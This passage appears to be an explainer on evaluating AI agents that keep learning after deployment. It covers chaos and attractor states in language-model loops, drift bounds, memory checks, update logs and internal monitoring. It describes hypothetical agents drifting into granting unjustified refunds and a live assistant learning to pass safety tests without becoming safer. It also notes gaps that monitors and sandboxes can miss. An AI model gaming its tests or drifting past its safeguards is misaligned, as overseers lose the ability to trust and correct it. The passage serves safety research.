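The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means that differences grow. If they double every session, a difference of 0.1% of the possible range grows to the whole range after ten sessions. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions. Weather forecasts can reach only a limited time ahead for the same reason.

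Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such behavior plausible in learning systems. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model. The resulting texts and internal states moved apart in sudden jumps, though they stayed within a limited range. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a small model's output back to it for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time.

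Both experiments compared texts and internal states, and two differently worded answers can reflect the same behavior, so neither experiment shows that an agent's safety is unpredictable. Kaplanski's runs also differed because the model's words are sampled partly at random, which is not chaos. But his result matters for sandbox experiments. If researchers give one copy of an agent an insistent customer and another a polite one, they also need pairs of copies with the same customer, to see how often the results differ by chance.

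### More than one stable end state

A sandbox can also miss a whole region of behavior. An attractor is a set of states that nearby paths enter and don't leave, and a system can have several. The shop's agent might have two. As long as its memory shows that explaining the policy earns good ratings, it keeps refusing unjustified refunds. Once its memory shows that granting them earns better ratings, each new refund strengthens that evidence, and the agent keeps granting them. A sandbox with only polite customers would produce the first pattern every time and miss the second.

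Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found stable end states in debates between language models. When two copies of the same model debated for 20 turns, the conversation settled into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. When different models debated, they drew each other away from their usual styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily. The end state depends largely on which models take part, which is encouraging for forecasting but also means that a sandbox with one kind of partner can mislead testers about how a system will behave with another.

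Proving that a system has one of these problems is much easier than ruling it out. Two nearly identical copies that develop differently are enough to demonstrate sensitivity, and one unexpected path can reveal another attractor. To rule these problems out, evaluators would need to know something about every state the system could reach. An attacker can also search for experiences missing from a sandbox.

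### Systems that are easier to predict

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose ways of learning that make these problems less likely. They suggest four directions, and each would have a cost in the shop:

| Design | Example in the shop's agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive updates, which shrink differences between copies | Each session halves the influence of earlier ones | The agent forgets useful lessons |
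| A deliberate choice of what the agent seeks | It avoids surprises, which makes it more stable, or seeks novelty, which makes it explore | Avoiding surprises can lock in a bad habit, and seeking novelty increases sensitivity |
| Gated adaptation, which limits how much experience accumulates | It stops learning after 50 conversations if forecasts are reliable only that far | It stops improving |
| Circuit breakers, which pause or undo learning | It returns to last week's memory when the monitor can no longer predict its path | The monitor has to notice in time |

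If contractive updates halve every difference each session, two copies of a system that start out different but then have the same experiences would differ by only about a thousandth of the original amount after ten sessions. Some existing memory designs are loosely similar, such as the one that favored recent messages and had fewer violations in the simulated offices.

Kaplanski's experiment also suggests that memory design affects how long a disturbance lasts. He inserted about 400 tokens of outside text into a run. When the model had access to only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs had not returned to their original group of texts by the end. When it had access to all the text, the share was about 50%, and it rose to 75% to 80% when he inserted 1,500 tokens.

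No one has yet shown that any of the four designs makes a general-purpose agent's behavior predictable over months. Developers are also free to ignore them. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect some companies, but not all, to adopt them because of market pressure and concern for reputation, and leave regulation to later work.

### Objections to the proposal

It may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system that avoids both chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only experiments can settle the question. The need for experiments is a good reason to build sandboxes, though it doesn't show that their forecasts will be reliable. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a collection of project ideas for safety researchers, leaves open whether anyone can overcome these obstacles. It recommends agents that keep their memories in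 ordinary language, so that people can read, edit and restore them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep existing monitors, such as filters on a model's output, for plainly harmful content, but they expect these filters to miss newly learned behavior or catch it too late. A developer who relied on them alone could miss the habit the shop's agent has learned, because each refund looks like an ordinary transaction and the pattern shows only in the growing number of refunds.

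Developers already explore what a model could become, by training it further before release and having testers attack it. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these exercises share the aim of mapping but make little use of information about how people will use the system. Their proposal therefore extends current practice more than it replaces it. Others point out that users already build agents in arrangements that no developer could test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard this as compatible with their position, since many of those agents also learn. But evaluators would then have a larger task, because they would have to sample arrangements as well as histories.

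The strongest practical objection to trajectory evaluation is that researchers could instead test a system thoroughly after every step, as they do in traditional online learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that this works for well-defined tasks but not for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. In a narrow domain, then, the older method may still be enough. A bank could run a payment agent through 100 scenarios every night and would hardly need a forecast. Trajectory evaluation is therefore most needed for general assistants, whose possible histories are also the hardest to sample.

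### Limits on drift and checks inside the model

Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, had proposed other safeguards in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026. He imagines a coding assistant whose weights change with use. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. Repeatedly testing the live assistant could make matters worse, because it might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by pausing learning during tests or by testing a copy.

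Barez proposes a drift bound, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger new tests. If the bound limits the share of situations in which the model acts differently, it limits c in the formula above. A bound on weight changes would not limit c by itself, since a small weight change can have a large effect on behavior.

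*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a similar measure for memory. Software converts the agent's current memory and a trusted record into vectors and calculates the distance between them. This measure could miss a small but important edit, such as the loss of "not" from a refund rule. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes enforcing a limit while the agent writes. The frozen version would take over whenever the learning model's word choices have diverged too far from its own.

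Barez also wants developers to keep update logs of what a model has learned from use. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a research model that adds to its own network while in service and keeps an audit trail for each decision, so researchers have tried logging on a moderate scale. A log can help explain a failure afterwards, but people can't use it to predict the next one unless they know which updates are dangerous.

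Another proposal is to keep a system's safety behavior in stable parts, separate from the parts that learn. The slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), from a conference on lifelong learning, list unchanging modules for core beliefs as an open question. Experiments with related designs are discouraging. In the ContinualDrive experiment, the adapter method left the planners' original weights untouched, but their driving still got much worse. The misevolution experiments found that new memories can weaken an agent's refusals even while its weights stay fixed. Separation protects a behavior only if the learning part cannot override the stable part. A $10,000 limit in a bank's payment software meets this condition, but a tendency to refuse stored in a network's weights may not.

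Barez's most ambitious idea is to check the mechanisms inside a model as well as its behavior. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce a model's refusals, software could examine them after every batch of updates and might detect damage while the model still passes its behavioral tests. Current methods for finding such features assume that the model stays the same, and Barez says that tracking them as the model learns is an unsolved research problem. He says that none of his policy proposals is fully developed either. A check of the weights alone would also miss the shop agent's refund habit, which is stored in its memory.
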